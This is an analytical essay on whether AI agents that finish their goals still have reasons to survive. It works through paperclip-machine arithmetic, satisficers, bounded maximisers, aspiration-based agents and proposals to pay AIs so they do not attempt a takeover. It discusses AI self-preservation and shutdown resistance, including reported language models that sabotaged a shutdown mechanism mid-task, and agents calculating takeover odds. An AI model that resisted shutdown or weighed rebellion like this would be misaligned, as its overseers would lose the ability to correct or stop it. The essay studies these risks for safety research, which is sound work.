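Deducting utility for electricity use can outweigh the benefit of guarding. If each day of running deducts 0.001 from the paperclip machine's utility, ten years of guarding would deduct about 3.65 and gain only 0.134, so the machine would have a reason to be off from the start. Cohen is less confident about more advanced agents, and says it is unclear how to build in the human sense that using energy is bad. An agent rewarded through a camera could also hide the deduction from itself by covering the lens.

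A deadline ends the reason to guard the paperclips even when electricity is free. In the ten-year example, if the paperclips are still there with five years left, the machine's reason to survive is down to about 0.071. With one year left it is 0.015, if the customer is coming tomorrow it is only about 0.00004, and when the date arrives it is 0. If the box burns the next morning, it makes no difference to the goal. The reason to guard declines gradually, whereas the reason to finish making the paperclips could be strongest just before the last one.

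AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* similarly exempts agents that care only about the near future from the claim that maximising utility tends to create an interest in controlling everything. Cohen makes the same exception for agents that care only about, for example, their next five rewards. Experimenting on the source of reward would use up much of the time such an agent cares about, so the fourth assumption may fail. The agent also has no use for a fortress that will protect the camera for a million years.

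Whether training produces agents with such short horizons is uncertain. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* considers AI systems that want reward for its own sake, and distinguishes those that care only about the current training episode from those that also care about later ones. A system of the first type loses nothing it values if developers withdraw it from use after the episode, so it has no reason to hide its behaviour to stay in use. The post tentatively estimates a 55% probability that reward-seeking systems in the near future will be of this type. It also warns that a system might come to care about later episodes while in use, after developers have finished most of their tests.

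## Agents that stop at good enough

A maximising agent has a reason to keep checking and guarding its paperclips because it prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance. An agent that treated either chance as good enough would have no such reason. The economist Herbert Simon coined "satisfice" in 1956 for choosing an option that is good enough without seeking the best. As *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) explains, Simon reasoned that real agents can't optimise over all possible futures because they have limited information, time and computing power.

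Satisficing also appeals to people who work on AI safety, because an agent that wants only enough of something might stop once it has it and leave everything else alone.

### Two reasons to stop searching

In *Rationality within Reason*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (1992) treats satisficing as a rule for ending a search. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while an optimiser keeps looking until the line ends or time runs out, then takes the best meal on offer.

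A subtler optimiser may also stop early, once the chance of finding something better, multiplied by its value, no longer justifies the effort of looking further. She and the satisficer may end up with the same meal, but Schmidtz points out that they stop for different reasons and need different information. The satisficer only has to judge the meal in front of him, while the optimiser has to estimate what is further down the line.

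The paperclip machine can stop checking either because another check isn't worth the lost utility or because its chance of success is already good enough. When each check lowers utility by 0.0005, the maximising machine stops after two checks, with about a 0.9999 chance of success. A satisficer that requires a chance of at least 0.9995 also stops after two, because the first check only gets it to 0.999. If each check lowers utility by a billionth of a unit instead, the maximiser makes seven checks, and if each lowers it by 0.002, the maximiser makes one. The satisficer makes two in both cases.

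Satisficing is easy to confuse with subtle optimising. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) uses the name "Simon's Satisficing" for an agent that stops planning once the marginal gain no longer exceeds the marginal cost. By Schmidtz's definition that agent is a subtle optimiser, and it would keep planning for as long as the gain exceeded the cost.

Schmidtz thinks satisficing is often rational for people because they have many goals. Someone who insisted on finding the best toothpaste would have less time for everything else, so settling for a decent brand makes their life as a whole go better. This defence doesn't apply to a machine whose only goal is 32 paperclips. It has no other goals that could use the time it saves, so it will satisfice only if its designers build it that way.

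A satisficer can have ambitious aims. Schmidtz's example is a person whose goal is to be a millionaire by thirty. A machine that would stop after making a trillion paperclips is also a satisficer, and it would be dangerous to live near.

### Three designs that sound alike

"A machine that is satisfied with 32 paperclips" could describe three different designs. Suppose the machine is 99.9% sure it has made its paperclips, and could become 99.99% sure by staying on for one more check that has no downside.

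| Design | Rule | Staying on to check |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of bounded utility | Take the plan with the highest expected utility, where utility can't exceed 1 | Required, because 0.9999 is higher than 0.999 |
| Satisficer | Accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 | Permitted, and so is switching off |
| Agent with an exact aim | Take a plan whose expected value equals the target | Required if the target is 0.9999, ruled out if it is 0.999 |

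The paperclip machine was already maximising a utility with an upper bound. That bound doesn't limit how much effort the machine will put into making sure it reaches the maximum.

Satisficers and bounded maximisers also treat gambles differently. In the forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose target is nine. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it doesn't keep recounting them. But a commenter points out that the same agent would also be satisfied with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which comes to ten on average. A bounded maximiser whose utility stopped rising at nine paperclips would consider that gamble almost worthless, so a satisficer can take greater risks than a bounded maximiser. This problem doesn't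 arise with an all-or-nothing goal, because expected utility is then just the probability of success.

### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 has the goal of *having made* 32 paperclips. It has finished, and is 0.99 sure of that. If it stays on and checks twice, its chance of success will be 0.9999. If the worker switches it off, the chance will stay at 0.99. By the usual subtraction, its reason to survive is 0.9999 − 0.99 = 0.0099. The satisficer doesn't act on this difference, because its rule compares each option only with 0.95. Both options exceed that threshold, so the rule allows it to stay on or be switched off.

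The threshold has to be chosen more carefully when the goal is to maintain something. In the example where the paperclips had to last ten years, their chance of lasting was 0.951 if the machine stayed on to guard them and 0.817 if it didn't. With a threshold of 0.8, both options are good enough, so a satisficer may stay on or let the worker switch it off. With a threshold of 0.95, only staying on is good enough, so the satisficer will guard its box and keep the worker from using the off switch, just as a maximiser would.

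*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the general rule that satisficing is the same as optimising if the threshold lies between the values of the best and second-best options. For anyone who wants that result, the paper recommends the midpoint, which here would be 0.884. A designer who wants the machine to accept being switched off should set the threshold below 0.817.

At a threshold of 0.99, neither option is good enough, so the machine needs another rule, such as looking for better defences. Halving the yearly risk three times gives the paperclips a 0.994 chance, which meets the threshold. A maximiser with free materials would halve the risk a fourth time.

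But if no defence can reach 0.99, the satisficer may never stop looking, and it has to keep running to look. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes the same problem in learning agents that choose repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards. When no option can meet the agent's standard, every option counts as a failure and the agent keeps exploring. The study compares this agent with one that adjusts its standard to what it observes. People also adjust their standards. Schmidtz describes a house-hunter who, after two disappointing weeks, accepts a house that would not have been good enough at the start.

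### Which acceptable plan?

Satisficing permits an agent to let the worker switch it off, but doesn't guarantee that it will. One of Armstrong's commenters complains that satisficing agents aren't well defined, because nothing settles what they do when they have two ways of meeting the target. Another replies that maximisers have the same problem. But exact ties are rare for a maximiser, whereas a satisficer is likely to have several acceptable plans nearly all the time.

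A satisficer can do far more than the minimum, because any plan that meets its threshold is acceptable. Suppose a machine has ten paperclips, a goal of 32, and a threshold of 0.95. It could carefully bend another 22, or it could take over a steelworks and make a billion. Both plans are acceptable if each has at least a 0.95 chance of producing 32 paperclips. Adding "and do it as fast as possible" doesn't help much, since, as a commenter points out, the machine would then be maximising speed.

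Designers might also require that the machine never let its expected utility fall back below the threshold. A commenter in the same discussion predicted that such an AI would blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because without new information its expected utility could never fall. Suppose the machine is 0.99 sure of its 32 paperclips and has run out of wire. If it looks again, it may find a cracked one that it can't replace, and its estimate will drop to 0. If it is off, it will never find out. The requirement therefore gives the machine a reason *not* to survive, because switching off protects its estimate while doing nothing for the paperclips.

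### Satisficers that become maximisers

Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer able to rewrite itself has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. Writing E for expected value and U for utility, the argument rests on this inequality:

**E(U, given an agent that maximises U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)**

A maximiser always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes chooses a worse one. So a satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target could instead become a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the strategy. This may be simpler for an agent that is good at improving itself. Armstrong allows an exception for cases where other agents punish maximisers, but concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

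The obvious objection is that a satisficer already above its threshold has no need to change. Armstrong replies that becoming a maximiser would in itself meet the requirement, whereas staying a satisficer might not. He added a commenter's example to the post. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is going on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses them.

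Sally knows that she won't refuse the nine, because nine is good enough. Her expected winnings are ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. So Sally's only acceptable option before the toss is to rewrite herself as a maximiser.

She has this problem because she judges one move at a time. Another commenter points out that an agent that chose a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong takes this to mean that such a satisficer would behave like a maximiser. That seems too strong, because a further comment notes that when several strategies meet the target, the agent can still choose between them by its original tie-breaking rule.

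The paperclip machine could be in Sally's position while it is working. With ten paperclips made, it has a 0.9 chance of finishing, and its threshold is 0.95. Suppose rewriting itself as a maximiser would raise the chance to 0.96. If no other plan reaches 0.95, it will rewrite itself. It will then be a maximiser when it makes the thirty-second paperclip, and it will check its work for as long as checking gains it anything.

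An agent that is still a satisficer when it finishes its goal has no reason to rewrite itself, because its chance of success is above the threshold either way. Armstrong's argument therefore applies mainly to unfinished goals, but it still makes satisficing an unreliable way to get an agent to stop, since the agent may turn itself into a maximiser before it finishes. The agent might also keep its own design and build a maximising helper. One commenter warns that such helpers may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer is satisfied, like the child agent that kept filling the cauldron.

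Another critic objects that Armstrong should have put the satisfaction in the utility function. If utility stopped rising at nine paperclips, the critic argues, the agent would be indifferent between being a satisficer and being a maximiser. Armstrong answers that this agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and the two agree that their dispute is about terminology. But the distinction matters for survival after success, because the bounded maximiser still has a reason to recount the paperclips in the box, while the satisficer may settle for its first count.

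### What "satisficers tend to seek power" means

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the earlier theorems about optimal agents and shutdown to agents that don't optimise. It covers any procedure that takes some setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. Roughly, a procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some reshuffling of the setting always turns a choice from the first set into a choice from the second.

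Their example is a simplified Pac-Man game in which Pac-Man either dies at once or survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. As with the workshop, the storeroom and being switched off, a maximiser picks death in only two of the six orders. In either of those, swapping death's utility with either fruit's would make the maximiser choose that fruit instead.

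If a satisficer replaces the maximiser and picks at random among endings worth at least 5, it always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both acceptable, so it survives half the time. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two orders and never less likely.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that if at least *n* different reshufflings can redirect the choice in this way, and no two lead to the same result, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the second set of outcomes as favour the first. If the outcomes have the right symmetry, this result covers every procedure that depends only on expected utility, including satisficing and aiming at an exact value. It does not cover a procedure that picks the first outcome whatever its setting, but no one could give such a procedure a different task.

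The theorem concerns tendencies across possible goals and not "facts about any fixed agent", as *The Veto Variable* (2026) puts it. People sometimes summarise it by saying that satisficers seek power for most variations of every utility function, which sounds like a statement about every agent. The "variations" are reshufflings of the utilities, and "most" leaves out ties, as in the earlier theorems.

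Turner and Tadepalli give an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for the starting state and nothing for any other. Any reasonable learning method will teach it to stay put. If that reward is swapped with the one for the end of the game, a good enough method would teach the agent to play through to the end. The theorem's count includes both agents, although only the second has a reason to move.

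For the finished paperclip machine, the random choice may matter more than the theorem. Turner and Tadepalli also consider a procedure that ignores utility and gives every ending the same probability. It usually keeps Pac-Man alive, because two of the three endings require survival. A finished satisficer that picks at random works in much the same way. It has made 32 paperclips in every future it can reach, so every future is acceptable. If the machine is running in 99 of those futures and switched off in one, it has a 99% chance of picking a future in which it is running.

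How much trouble this causes depends on what the machine picks at random. A footnote in the paper distinguishes turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a randomly chosen destination. A machine that chose randomly between barring the door and leaving it open would bar it half the time, but one that chose a random future and steered competently towards it would nearly always resist the worker, even though it had no reason to survive. The count of 99 futures depends on how the designers divided them up, which is the weakness Thorstad found in arguments from counting states.

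Designers can replace a satisficer's random choice among acceptable options with a rule, such as never touching the off switch when leaving it alone is acceptable. If its threshold is low enough, the satisficer can follow this rule and still meet its own standard, whereas a maximiser that is slightly unsure whether it has made enough paperclips would lose expected utility by following it.

### Aiming at a range

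Jobst Heitzig and several collaborators have designed agents around this freedom. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent with no utility function to maximise. Its user chooses some quantities to track and specifies which expected totals are acceptable, and these acceptable totals are the agent's aspiration. One example is to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each.

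The agent first works out which expected totals it could achieve. At each step it picks a candidate action, and if that action would make the expected total too high or too low, it gives some probability to an action with the opposite effect. It then updates its aspiration for the next step. Suppose the paperclip machine has to make 32 paperclips in expectation but can only run batches of 30 or 40. It runs the large batch with probability 0.2, since 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 30 = 32. The box will never hold exactly 32, which is why Dima and colleagues suggest also preferring actions that keep the variation in the total low.

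In this framework, a satisficer is an agent whose acceptable range runs from its threshold to the highest achievable value. Because the maximum is always acceptable, a machine told to make at least 32 paperclips is free to make as many as it can. A range of 30 to 34 rules this out. The framework's algorithm also tends to shrink the range as it runs, so an agent that starts as a satisficer may later acquire an upper limit and avoid maximising in more situations.

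Once such a machine has 32 paperclips, its remaining aspiration is for that number not to change much. It can meet this aspiration by standing idle or being switched off, but not by making another thousand paperclips.

An upper limit on the chance of success is riskier. Suppose the ten-year machine has to keep that chance between 0.8 and 0.9. It can be off the whole time, for a chance of 0.817, or guard the box for five years and then switch off, for a chance of 0.882. Staying on throughout would raise the chance to 0.951, so the limit rules that out. But if the worker buys a vault that gives the paperclips a 0.951 chance with the machine off, the chance is already too high, and the machine has a reason to stay on and damage its own paperclips.

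Dima and colleagues mention a form of aspiration that would avoid this. It sets a minimum probability for each desirable event and a maximum for each undesirable one. A designer could require at least a 0.95 chance that the paperclips last, and at most a 0.001 chance that the machine resists being switched off. If the worker is certain to reach for the switch on the first day, no plan meets both requirements, because the paperclips have only a 0.817 chance of lasting unguarded. The designer would at least learn this beforehand, since the first step of the method is to find an aspiration that the agent can meet.

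Several safety criteria can then guide the choice among acceptable actions. One is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it malfunctioned or wanted to. Suppose one step is left and a running machine could take any of eight actions, each with a different, certain result. Its disordering potential is log 8, or about 2.1. If being off leaves only one possible future, the figure is log 1 = 0. This criterion would give a machine that has completed its goal a mild preference for being off. Dima and colleagues advise that the agent should not optimise the safety criteria either, and suggest using them only to make some actions more probable than others.

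Their agents are a good answer to the problem that a satisficer may still maximise. Aiming at a range doesn't by itself answer Turner and Tadepalli, whose theorem covers any rule based on expected utility alone, so much of the answer has to come from the safety criteria. The model also makes convenient assumptions. The agent already has a model of its world, the world has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one, and every task ends. That last assumption isn't guaranteed to hold for a machine left running in a workshop after it makes its last paperclip.

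### Recent tests

Experiments in which a system picks a high-scoring option rather than the top-scoring one have had modestly encouraging results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied robot-control models that propose many candidate actions, which a second system scores. As the number of candidates grows, always choosing the highest-scoring one increasingly favours actions that the scorer has overrated. The experimenters instead tried drawing at random from the high scorers among 75 candidates. Without any scoring, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely, and the better settings for the random draw raised this by about eight or nine percentage points. Most of the gain disappeared when the selection was very loose, because it then discarded useful information in the scores.

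*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that AI should satisfice across several objectives, meeting a threshold for each without pushing any of them to the extreme. Meeting one threshold would not make up for missing another. Armstrong had argued that many thresholds reduce to one, because an agent can track whichever target it is doing worst on. A commenter replied that the number still matters, since an agent whose targets include hundreds of human concerns would find it harder to neglect the rest.

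Language models have had trouble keeping as few as two quantities near their targets. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini to keep a quantity close to a target for 100 steps while it drifted at random. At each step the model saw its rewards and full history, then chose how much to add. Going too far above or below the target brought a penalty. With one quantity, both models mostly succeeded, and they were able to do nothing when nothing was needed.

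With two independent quantities, both models often began well and then drove one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini started adding 15, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time to a quantity that was supposed to stay near 100. By then the quantity was almost 11,000 too high. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or falling back on a habit of maximising.

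These models are small and old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment also didn't test a satisficing design. The limits were only in the instructions and the rewards, and nothing in how the models chose enforced them, so a model could understand that 100 was enough and still add another 325.

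## Other goals and later tasks

Most agents that people want to build would have more than one goal. The argument that a finished goal leaves an agent no reason to survive assumes that the agent has no other final goal. This is true of the paperclip machine only because the example gives it just one. If the machine had another goal, it might have a reason to survive that is unrelated to paperclips.

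### Adding up the reasons

Suppose an agent's utility is a weighted sum of how far it achieves each of its goals. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so its reason to survive is also a sum. Each goal contributes:

**weight of the goal × (expected achievement if the agent stays on − expected achievement if someone switches it off)**

Suppose the paperclip machine also has the goal of painting a sign for the workshop door, with a weight of 0.1. The machine has a 0.8 chance of painting the sign if it stays on, and the worker has a 0.3 chance of painting it if the machine is shut down. The paperclips, with a weight of 1, are certain to be finished either way, so they contribute 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The sign contributes 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05, so the machine's total reason to survive is 0.05.

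When the machine had made only ten paperclips, they contributed 0.7 and the sign hardly mattered. Now only the sign affects the machine's choices, although the machine gives the sign no more weight than before. An agent that finishes its main goal will act on whatever minor goals it has left.

The small reasons to survive that remain after an agent finishes its goals also add up. A second check on the paperclips was worth 0.0004. If the machine had finished a hundred such goals and could run a check worth that much on each, its reasons to survive would total 0.04, almost as much as it has from the unpainted sign.

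One unfinished goal is therefore enough to give an agent a reason to survive, provided no other goal outweighs it. Thorstad's objection that some goals count against self-preservation applies here. Suppose the machine also wants to respect the worker's decisions, with a weight of 0.2. If the worker decides to switch it off, resisting scores 0 on this goal and allowing the shutdown scores 1, so the goal contributes 0.2 × (0 − 1) = −0.2 to the case for resisting. Adding the 0.05 from the sign gives a total of −0.15, so the machine should let the worker reach the switch.

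The utilities of separate goals don't always add up like this. A customer might want the paperclips and the sign as a set, so that the machine gets utility 1 for both and nothing for either alone. If the workshop permanently runs out of paint for the sign, the machine has no reason to make the remaining paperclips, or to survive, even though it has met neither goal.

### A mind with many preferences

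Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI would probably never be so satisfied that it left people alone. They make this argument in *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they start with human preferences. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't keep stockpiling more. The wish to make the world better has no such limit, so a person who has both preferences is never satisfied overall.

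Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of an AI with many complex preferences, most of which it could satisfy with the output of a single nuclear power plant. One preference that is never fully satisfied, or one goal that it never stopped checking or guarding, would be enough to make it want all the resources it could get. They think even an AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could probably find ways to keep checking and guarding that goal.

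They add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be hard or impossible to satisfy fully. For example, if each goal has an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, an agent with ten goals has about a 40% chance of having at least one, and an agent with fifty has about a 92% chance.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the goals are independent. The same training produces all of a system's goals, and it might make them alike. If all fifty goals concerned only the conversation in progress, none of them would give the AI a reason to survive past it. The number of goals therefore matters much less than whether training reliably limits all of them in this way.

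An insatiable preference can also be weak, as when each paperclip matters less to the machine than the one before. If the machine also cares about respecting the worker's decisions, that concern may easily outweigh its desire for another paperclip. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI such a concern. The main disagreement seems to be about whether anyone does, and adding up preferences doesn't settle that.

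They acknowledge that the argument from sums is a simplification, and give their underlying reason in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement. They think a planner that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes only a little and avoids building anything else that pushes harder. Training might produce an AI that acts as if it is easily satisfied, but they expect this to be a superficial fix that wouldn't last as the AI became much more capable. They present this as a recurring lesson of past research on the problem. Their prediction is about minds that don't exist yet, so it is much harder to check than the arithmetic.

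In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith discusses the book's argument and is more optimistic that AIs with strange drives might still reject opportunities to seize power. But he thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs of this kind would be extremely dangerous.

### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

An AI may have preferences that its developers didn't intend, and some of these may be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares such preferences to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral ideal, but good people feel it, and most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. Developers who refuse an AI something they could easily provide may likewise give it a needless reason to work against them.

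The main example is an AI that wants a high reward for each task. Developers could promise it the maximum reward at the end of every task unless they caught it undermining their control. If the AI didn't care which version of the model they kept using, they could train it on that reward and then discard the updated model. Redwood Research suggests offering the AI something it values as much as a 99% chance of getting the outcome it most wants among those that take few resources to provide. If all its unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy, it should then cooperate as long as its chance of a successful takeover is below 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their promise. An AI that is 80% confident they will do so would need a better than 79% chance of success for rebelling to be worthwhile.

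Finding out what an AI wants is harder. Redwood Research offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a charitable donation and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences of its own, and it is unclear how far to believe these denials.

The proposal also has a problem if an AI is 90% motivated by preferences that are cheap to satisfy and 10% by ambitious ones, because satisfying the cheap ones leaves the ambitious ones to determine what it does. Redwood Research compares this to people fundamentally opposed to a regime, who have more time to organise a rebellion once they no longer have to struggle for food. But it adds that the cheap preferences still make the AI reluctant to be caught, because it would lose its payments. The paperclip machine's finished goal can't restrain it in this way, because no threat can change the fact that it has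 made 32 paperclips.

But if the AI cares about its payments for later tasks, those payments give it a reason to survive as well as to behave well.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes satisfying AIs whose appetite never quite ends. It recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar's worth of resources matters less to them than the one before. Its running example uses this utility function for an AI with resources worth w dollars:

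**u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)**

This AI always prefers more, but its utility can never reach 1. A 50% chance of seizing the whole universe is worth almost exactly 0.5 to it. Receiving $394 is worth about 0.98, so even if the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay, the offer is worth slightly over 0.5 and the AI accepts it. If the payments are spread over time and the AI discounts later ones by 10% a year, the offer comes to about ten cents a day.

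The same function shows how an AI could have an insatiable preference but very little reason to resist shutdown. Suppose the AI already has its $394, and a trust will spend the money on the AI's goals after it is shut down. Staying on can add at most about 0.02 to its utility. If resisting carries a 3% risk of forfeiting the money, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.98, or about 0.03, so the AI does better to accept shutdown. If it were paid only a daily wage that stopped at shutdown, it would have much more to gain by staying on.

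Paying the AI in points that its developers control would be cheaper, but *Risk-Averse AIs* warns that the AI might also want paperclips without limit. Its preferences as a whole would then be insatiable, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. Resources are different because an AI can turn them into almost anything it values. A rational, well-informed AI can't be cautious about resources and still be willing to gamble everything for paperclips, since it needs resources to make them. This is a good answer to the argument from many preferences, because the training restricts how the AI values all the things it wants taken together, so developers don't have to identify each one.

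The answer depends on AIs being as cautious when they have a real chance to take over the world as they were with small sums of money. The paper cites initial experiments in which language models' caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to questions about astronomically high stakes. It acknowledges that small payments won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain it could take over. Redwood Research accepts a similar limit for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

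### Goals the agent does not have yet

An agent that has finished everything it cares about may still expect someone to give it more to do. Suppose the worker plans to reprogram the paperclip machine tomorrow so that its only goal is to make 100 staples. The machine knows this, and knows that it will then have a strong reason to survive. Does that give it a reason to survive tonight?

On Bostrom's account, a later task does not give an agent a reason to survive now, because an agent's reasons come from its current goals. Tonight the machine's utility depends only on paperclips. A future with 100 staples and a future with none are both worth 1 to it, so its reason to survive is 1 − 1 = 0. People do provide for desires they expect to have later, for instance by saving for retirement, but most people already care about how their own lives will go, and that concern covers their later desires.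 The machine has no such concern unless its designers gave it one.

The same account implies that the machine should resist the reprogramming if it still has paperclips to make. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. That may be right about rationality in general, but an agent that maximises expected utility compares its options before the change. If switching to staples cuts the chance of 32 paperclips from 0.9 to 0.2, the machine has a reason of strength 0.7 to refuse. Once the paperclips are certainly finished, the change can't reduce that chance, and both sides of the dispute should expect the machine to be indifferent.

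Designers might try to make later goals count by having the agent value achieving whatever goal it has at each moment. A commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* points out that such an agent would want to rewrite itself immediately to have very easy goals. If it had already made 32 paperclips, having made 32 paperclips would be an ideal goal. It would then score 1 at every step without doing anything, so it would have a reason to keep running for as many steps as possible and to refuse the task of making staples.

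An agent with no interest in its future goals may still acquire dangerous ones. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that an AI whose preferences are easy to satisfy could pick up an ambitious goal by chance, or because someone gave it a particularly ambitious task. An agent that is indifferent to survival now may therefore not stay indifferent, even if it does nothing now to bring about the new goal.

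### An assistant with a queue of tasks

The tasks an agent expects to be given later do give it a reason to survive if one of its present goals refers to them. For example, an assistant might have the standing goal of serving whoever instructs it. Finishing its current task doesn't complete that goal, so the assistant is more like the machine that has to make 32 paperclips every day than the machine that has to make a single batch.

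The strength of the reason depends on what "serving" means. Suppose the assistant expects five orders tomorrow and has a 0.9 probability of completing each one. If someone switches it off tonight, the customers will take their orders to another assistant, which has a 0.6 probability of completing each one.

| Present goal | Utility if it stays on | Utility if switched off | Reason to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
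| To have completed today's order, which is done | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| To carry out as many orders as possible itself | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| To have its customers' orders carried out by anyone | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Never to fail an order it receives (−1 for each failure) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The assistant whose goal is to avoid failures would prefer to be off, because it can't fail to carry out orders it never receives. All four assistants might behave alike during the day, and a designer could have meant any of them by "a helpful assistant".

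If obeying an order to shut down counts for 1, like obeying any other order, the assistant that wants to carry out as many orders as possible will disobey, giving up 1 tonight for an expected 4.5 tomorrow. The assistant that wants its customers served, no matter by whom, will also disobey, but by a narrower margin. For it, obeying is worth 1 + 3 = 4, counting the 3 orders it expects its replacement to complete, and disobeying is worth 4.5. It would obey if its replacement completed each order with a probability of 0.8, since obeying would then be worth 1 + 4 = 5. Designers who don't want to rely on finding a good replacement could give an order to shut down more weight than other orders.

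### A narrow reason or a general tendency

Commenters on Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) debated whether a language model that resists shutdown in the middle of a task cares only about that task or has some standing reason to survive. The post discussed models that had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems but complied when the shutdown order came after they had finished. It attributed the resistance to unclear instructions about which order took priority.

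A commenter objected that this missed the interesting part. The commenter thought the models had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help with their task, and that explicit instructions could still override that reasoning. Telling a model to allow shutdown might fix this one behaviour, the commenter argued, but developers couldn't list every harmful action that might be useful to it. The commenter also expected such reasoning to become stronger as developers trained models on longer tasks.

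One of the post's authors replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because being shut down now would prevent it from finishing a task it was given. In the general kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override this. The author thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results but did not claim that the results ruled out the general kind.

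The commenter argued that the danger does not depend on this distinction. A model could start every session with a different goal, work out each time that survival would serve it, and act on that. It would need no lasting goal or sense of identity, and the risk would be about the same. For example, if one session in 10,000 led to resistance and a company ran a million sessions a day, there would be a hundred cases a day, even if nothing carried over between sessions.

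The author saw control as the central issue. If people can set a model's goals in each session, they can also set limits that take priority over the task, such as never doing anything its creators would disapprove of if they were fully informed. A model with a lasting goal of its own might not follow such instructions. But when someone asked whether telling the models to obey the user's intent would have stopped them from resisting shutdown, the answer was no, because the models didn't know what the user intended in such a strange situation. Some had thought the shutdown order was part of the test.

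The commenter is right that a narrow reason to survive can be dangerous, particularly when the task is long or has no natural end. Another comment in the thread gives the example of a model told to run a paperclip factory and produce more, a task that could continue for years. But a narrow reason limits what a model has reason to plan. A model whose only goal is to solve today's maths problems gains nothing by hiding a copy of itself for next month, whereas a model with a general goal of surviving might.

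The two sides largely agree about what happens after a task is done. The author's narrow reason ends with the task, so a model with no other goal should accept being switched off. The commenter's argument implies the same, since a model that derives its reasons from its current goal will have none once that goal is complete. The commenter would expect the reason to return with the next unfinished task, and the author would expect clear instructions to limit it. Between tasks, a model with no unfinished work and no standing goal that referred to later work would resist only if it had a general tendency to self-preservation.

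## Survival valued for its own sake

The simplest general tendency of this kind would be a terminal survival drive, a final goal of continuing to exist or operate. The argument from completion depends on the agent having no such goal. An agent that has one may keep resisting shutdown after it finishes its work.

### An agent whose only goal is to stay intact

The survival agent described by Ring and Orseau has this drive and nothing else. In their model, an agent is a program, and its environment can read and rewrite that program. If c₀ is the agent's original code and cₜ is its code at step t, its utility at that step is:

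**uₜ = 1 if cₜ = c₀, and 0 otherwise**

The agent adds up its expected utility over the next m steps, giving each step the same weight. Suppose m is 100, the code has a 0.99 chance of staying unaltered at each step, and any alteration is permanent. The agent can expect about 63 intact steps. If someone rewrites the code now, the agent can expect none, so its reason to survive is about 63. The 100 steps always start from the present, so after a thousand steps its reason to survive is still about 63.

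Valuing survival for its own sake can make an agent very cautious. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the agent considers the deletion likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the environment later becomes harmless. The agent benefits from learning which dangers to avoid, but it explores only where that seems safe.

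### Adding a small drive to the paperclip machine

Suppose the paperclip machine gets utility 1 for having made 32 paperclips, plus 0.001 for each day it runs. It expects to run for another 100 days unless someone switches it off. Then:

**reason to survive = gain in the chance of 32 paperclips + 0.001 × expected extra days**

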